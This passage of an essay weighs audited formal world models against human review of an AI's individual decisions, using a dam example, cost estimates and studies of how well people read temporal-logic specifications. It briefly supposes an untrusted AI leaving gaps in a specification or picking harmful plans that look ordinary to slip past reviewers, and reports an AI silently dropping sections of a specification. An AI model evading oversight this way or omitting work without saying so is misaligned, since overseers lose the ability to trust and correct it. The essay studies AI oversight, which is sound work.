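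A modeller can instead try to predict what people will do, but this makes the model larger. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an AI with general intelligence. Such a model could be as hard to read as the AI it is meant to constrain, and the chess argument would no longer apply.

### When an audit pays for itself

A formal model stays the same while people audit it, and they can divide up the work. A hydrologist can read the part on rain and run-off while a mechanical engineer reads the part on gates, so ten specialists can finish a 2,000-hour audit in five weeks, though somebody still has to check that the parts fit together. People have to approve or reject an AI's daily plan before the gates move, and each plan may raise questions about rain, gates and the town, so several specialists may have to look at every one.

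The biggest advantage of a formal approach is that people can reuse the specification and the verification method. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that if developers must pay the full cost of a safety measure again for every new system, they have a reason to cut corners. Once people have a good specification and a practical way to verify systems against it, checking each new system could cost much less.

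Some illustrative figures show how this works for decisions. Suppose the audit costs A = 2,000 hours, judging one decision costs d = 2 hours, and checking that the model still applies to a decision costs c = 0.5 hours. After n decisions, reviewing the model has cost A + cn hours and judging the decisions has cost dn. The model is cheaper if

n > A / (d − c) = 2,000 / 1.5 ≈ 1,330.

At one plan a day, the audit takes about three years and eight months to save as much time as it required. This result depends heavily on the check taking half an hour. If the check took an hour and three quarters, recovering the time spent on the audit would take 8,000 decisions, or 22 years.

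The formula also holds only if one audit lasts forever. If silt and new farms change the river, reviewers might have to spend 500 hours a year updating the audit. With the half-hour checks, the model would then take about 683 hours a year, compared with 730 for judging every plan. At a saving of 47 hours a year, it would take 42 years to make up for the original 2,000. If the yearly update took 550 hours, the model would never save time.

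The case for a formal model is stronger when decisions are more frequent. A controller that adjusts the gates every minute makes 1,330 decisions in about 22 hours. Judging each one for two hours would keep 120 reviewers busy around the clock. Even the half-hour check would need 30, so a runtime monitor would have to do that check instead. Without a model, the realistic option for a system this fast is to judge a small sample of decisions and hope the rest are similar.

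### One fault or many chances to miss

Auditing a formal model and reviewing an AI's decisions also fail in different ways. Suppose reviewers have an independent 80% chance of catching each harmful plan. Suppose the audited model has a 50% chance of still containing a fault that lets every harmful plan through, and that without such a fault it blocks them all.

| Harmful plans proposed | At least one gets past the reviewers | At least one gets past the model | Average number past the reviewers | Average number past the model |
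|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 50% | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 2 | 5 |

If each harmful plan does a little damage, the reviewers are better in every row, because what matters is the average number of harmful plans that get through. If a single harmful plan would break the dam, the model is better once the AI has proposed four or more, even though the model has an even chance of being faulty.

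Assuming that reviewers' misses are independent can overstate their reliability. If they always miss one kind of plan, the AI can propose that kind every day, and they will fail as completely as a faulty model would. They may also get careless. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two roundtables at which researchers and practitioners said that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny, which makes manual review an unreliable safeguard. These are the participants' impressions, not measurements. The paper concludes that people's defining skill will be judging whether a specification captures what its users intended. That may be right, but people who skim thousands of lines of code could also skim a long specification.

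### What each reviewer can see

A hydrologist who reads a plan to release 30 units of water tomorrow will think of the town downstream, even though the town isn't in the specification, because she can apply everything she knows about the valley to one case. To find the same gap by reading the model, she has to notice that something is missing from a document whose statements about water may all be true.

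An omission from a set of axioms can last a long time, as it did in the paper's own example, Euclid's axioms. The first proof in Euclid's book uses the point where two circles cross, but none of his axioms guarantees that they cross. Mathematicians supplied the missing axioms only in the late nineteenth century, about 2,000 years later. The gap did little harm because anyone who draws the circles can see that they cross, but an untrusted author could leave out something that matters.

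AI can also leave things out of a specification without any bad motive. Farchi, whose AI-written banking specification allowed transfers out of other people's accounts, reports that the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections once a specification grew past a few pages. When he let it choose the specification's structure, it left out the starting conditions without saying so.

Judging an AI's decisions one by one can also miss harm. A plan to release 4 units a day looks ordinary, and whether it floods the dam depends on ten days of inflow. To judge it, the hydrologist has to rely on her own idea of the river, which is also a model, though nobody has written it down or audited it. Single decisions are therefore harder to judge when the harm builds up over many steps than when it shows in the proposal itself, and an AI that wanted to cause harm would choose a plan that looks ordinary.

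### How well people read formal statements

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events, using words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand it. Their subjects included two groups of students from a logic course and 29 researchers who had used the notation before, most of whom worked in formal verification. They had to write a formula from an English sentence, explain a formula in English, and decide whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula.

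| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judging one sequence against a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The last row adds up the misreadings that Greenman and colleagues list for those questions, so it may miss a few errors of other kinds. People did best with a concrete case, which supports the advocates of judging decisions. But reviewers of a model mostly have to read formulas, and people read formulas better than they write them. The researchers concluded that their subjects generally read formulas well. They had also picked questions that had confused earlier students, so the error rates for ordinary formulas are probably lower.

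Some of the misreadings would matter in auditing a dam's model. In this notation, "it rains until the wind turns" implies that the wind will turn. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, missed this kind of implication at least once. An auditor who made the same mistake would not notice that the model rules out endless rain. Another common mistake involved "always". Without that word, the formula "the level is below 100" applies only to the first day.

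An auditor also has to work out what a formula permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, a related notation that can also express quantities and times, such as "the level stays below 100 from hour 0 to hour 240". They showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a formula that limited how the blue team could move. Each person had to say whether every plan allowed by the formula would win, whether some allowed plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the formula.

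The average score was 45%. Half of the formulas were valid, meaning that every allowed plan would win, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People answered "valid" too often, so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about the dangerous ones, which allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

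Translating the formulas into indented English did not help significantly, and neither did drawing them as decision trees, although people preferred the English. This is discouraging for Farchi's proposal to hide the formal notation and show people a readable version. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier research by Vinter on computer scientists trained in Z, the notation that Farchi's AI used. These computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to things in the real world, as nearly every line in a model of a river does.

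Siu then worked on a follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which tried to make people think harder about what each formula allows. The 55 participants judged formulas valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. One group had to draw three winning routes that satisfied a formula before calling it valid, or one losing route that satisfied it before calling it invalid. Another group did the same with software that checked whether their routes satisfied the formula. The groups scored 66% and 67%, and a control group that drew nothing scored 62%. The differences were not significant.

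At these rates, nobody could reliably audit a long model unaided. An auditor with a 65% chance of judging each formula correctly would have about a 1.3% chance of judging ten such formulas without a mistake.

In some ways, the game is a poor test of guaranteed safe AI. If somebody writes down what winning means, a verifier can check whether every allowed plan wins, because that is a question about logical consequences. In the audit, people instead have to decide whether each premise is true of the river. Hurley and colleagues reply that winning stood in for goals that are harder to write down, such as completing a task safely. If people can't tell whether a formula achieves a goal this simple, they will probably do worse with a vague one.

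The game also shows that judging a decision can be easy. The red players don't move, and in the follow-up a route has at most 30 steps, so anyone can trace it with a finger and see whether it wins. Judging plans one at a time would surely work better here than reading the formula.

### Experts reviewing specifications that AI wrote

Experts do much better when they have a precise text to compare with. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Lean specifications for programming problems. Each specification includes two versions of the condition a correct answer must meet, one for reading and one that a computer can run on test cases. A separate theorem states that the two versions agree.

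One expert reviewed 300 of the problems and found errors in 21, including 12 with faulty specifications. For nine of those 12, somebody had already proved the theorem, which was possible because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. Attempts to prove the theorem exposed five faulty specifications, two of which the expert had missed, bringing the known total to 14. If the expert also caught about three in five of the rest, there would be about 20 in total, with six still hidden. Five cases are too few to rely on, and errors that show up in proofs may be easier or harder to spot than others.

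Wang and colleagues then trained two models to write specifications, and two reviewers examined 100 outputs that had passed all the automatic checks. The reviewers didn't know which model had written each output or what the checks had found. They rejected ten. Both reviewers read 20 of the outputs and agreed on all 20, finding the same two errors.

In all ten errors, the specification left out an input limit stated in the problem, such as a maximum value. Reviewers could find these omissions by checking the specification against the problem's list of limits. The omissions are also fairly harmless, because they require the program to handle extra inputs, much as a dam model might allow an inflow that never occurs. Omissions from a river model are harder to find because nobody has a complete list of what belongs in it, and they can be dangerous. For example, a model that leaves out melting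 snow would underestimate the inflow.

Asking people whether a specification looks good is a much weaker check. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications for 14 functions from real software projects. On average, they rated the AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the function and for capturing what it should do. The AI's specifications may have been that good, but the students weren't asked to find planted faults, so the ratings don't show that they would have noticed a bad one.

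Siu and colleagues suggest giving people several specifications to choose between, or showing example behaviours beside each formula. Both would let auditors reason about concrete cases, which they do better than reasoning about formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a person never reads a formula. The person labels sequences of events as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, and the system works out the formula. The method's designers have not yet tested it with human users.

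### How long specifications are

An audit also takes more work when there is more text to read. In 2009 the developers of seL4 reported that their kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and an abstract specification of about 4,900 lines. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof from the same year, needed about 4,200 lines to define the languages involved and about 5,900 for the compiler itself. IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project from 2015, verified a library that keeps several computers in sync. The library's specification took 85 lines, not counting some definitions shared with other programs, and its code took about 2,900.

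| System | Specification | Code | Lines of code per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 | 8,700 | 1.8 |
| CompCert | 4,200 | 5,900 | 1.4 |
| IronFleet's library | 85 | 2,900 | 34 |

The ratios are rough because the three projects count lines in different languages, but they differ because the specifications cover different amounts. seL4's specification describes everything the kernel does, and CompCert's has to define whole programming languages. IronFleet's requires only that the group of computers behave like a single one. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes a specification, which describes what a system does, from a property, which is something that should always or never be true. A property can be very short because it leaves most of the system's behaviour unspecified.

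Farchi's banking service grew from 106 lines to 265 when he added scheduled transfers, but the property that transfers never change the total amount of money, and its proof, stayed the same. Anyone could audit that property in a minute, but it doesn't restrict whose money moves. The rest of the specification also grew when he added a clock and a list of planned transfers.

At 100 lines an hour, somebody could read a 4,900-line specification in 49 hours. By the earlier formula, auditing a dam model of that length would break even after 33 decisions instead of 1,330. But reading a world model takes much less time than checking whether it is accurate. A line that limits the inflow to 5 units a day takes seconds to read, but it might take weeks to check against flood records.

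### ARIA's attempt to make large models readable

In 2024 ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. It planned a common mathematical language, and software in which people could write world models and specifications, audit them and check proofs against them. It also planned to develop specialised AI to help write the models and find the proofs, and to test the results in industries such as energy. The first grants paid for theory, much of it on how to combine different kinds of model in one framework.

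When ARIA dropped the specialised AI in late 2025, the emphasis moved to the tools and the people who use them. When Ammann published her thesis in May 2026, tools for documents as large as she expects still had to be built.

The new emphasis is sensible, but the field has rarely checked whether its formal documents are readable. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret their temporal-logic specifications. Only three cited any evidence from the social sciences, and none tested the claim with human readers.

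ARIA could run the missing test with 30 engineers, each working 40 hours, and a reservoir model with planted faults. Ten would audit the model with the new tools, ten would audit it by reading the plain files, and ten would ignore it and judge an AI's water release plans. The experiment would take 1,200 hours of engineers' time, less than the illustrative audit. It would show which group lets the fewest harmful plans through and whether the tools help.

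### Where each side is right

Advocates of formal models are right about systems that make many similar decisions in a slowly changing part of the world. Their case is stronger if experts already have a list of what can go wrong, as with gates, pumps and power lines, and if a single failure would be a disaster. A short model must also leave the AI enough freedom to be useful. If it has to allow for every possible storm or human action, people can audit it easily, but it may block every plan.

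Critics are right that an AI's judgment is easier to audit than a formal model when decisions are few or very different from one another, and their harm is visible in the proposal. Suppose an AI advises a government on a single pension reform. A world model would have to predict how millions of people would change their work and savings, and the government would use the model only once. Reviewers with 2,000 hours could spend all of them on the proposal, asking several economists to challenge it. They would probably understand the proposal better than a model that an AI wrote to justify it.

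Neither method works well for a chatbot that answers millions of people a day. Nobody can judge every answer, and nobody has a model of how the answers affect readers.

The dam's hydrologists could divide their hours between auditing the model and reading unusual plans. The verifier would check every plan against the model, and a person would also read any plan unlike those of past years, such as one for a very large release. If 30 plans a year were unusual, reading them would take about 60 hours and give somebody a chance to consider the effect on the town. A plan to release 4 units a day in a wet spring would not look unusual, so the hydrologists should spend most of their auditing hours on the model's inflow bound, which lets that plan pass.
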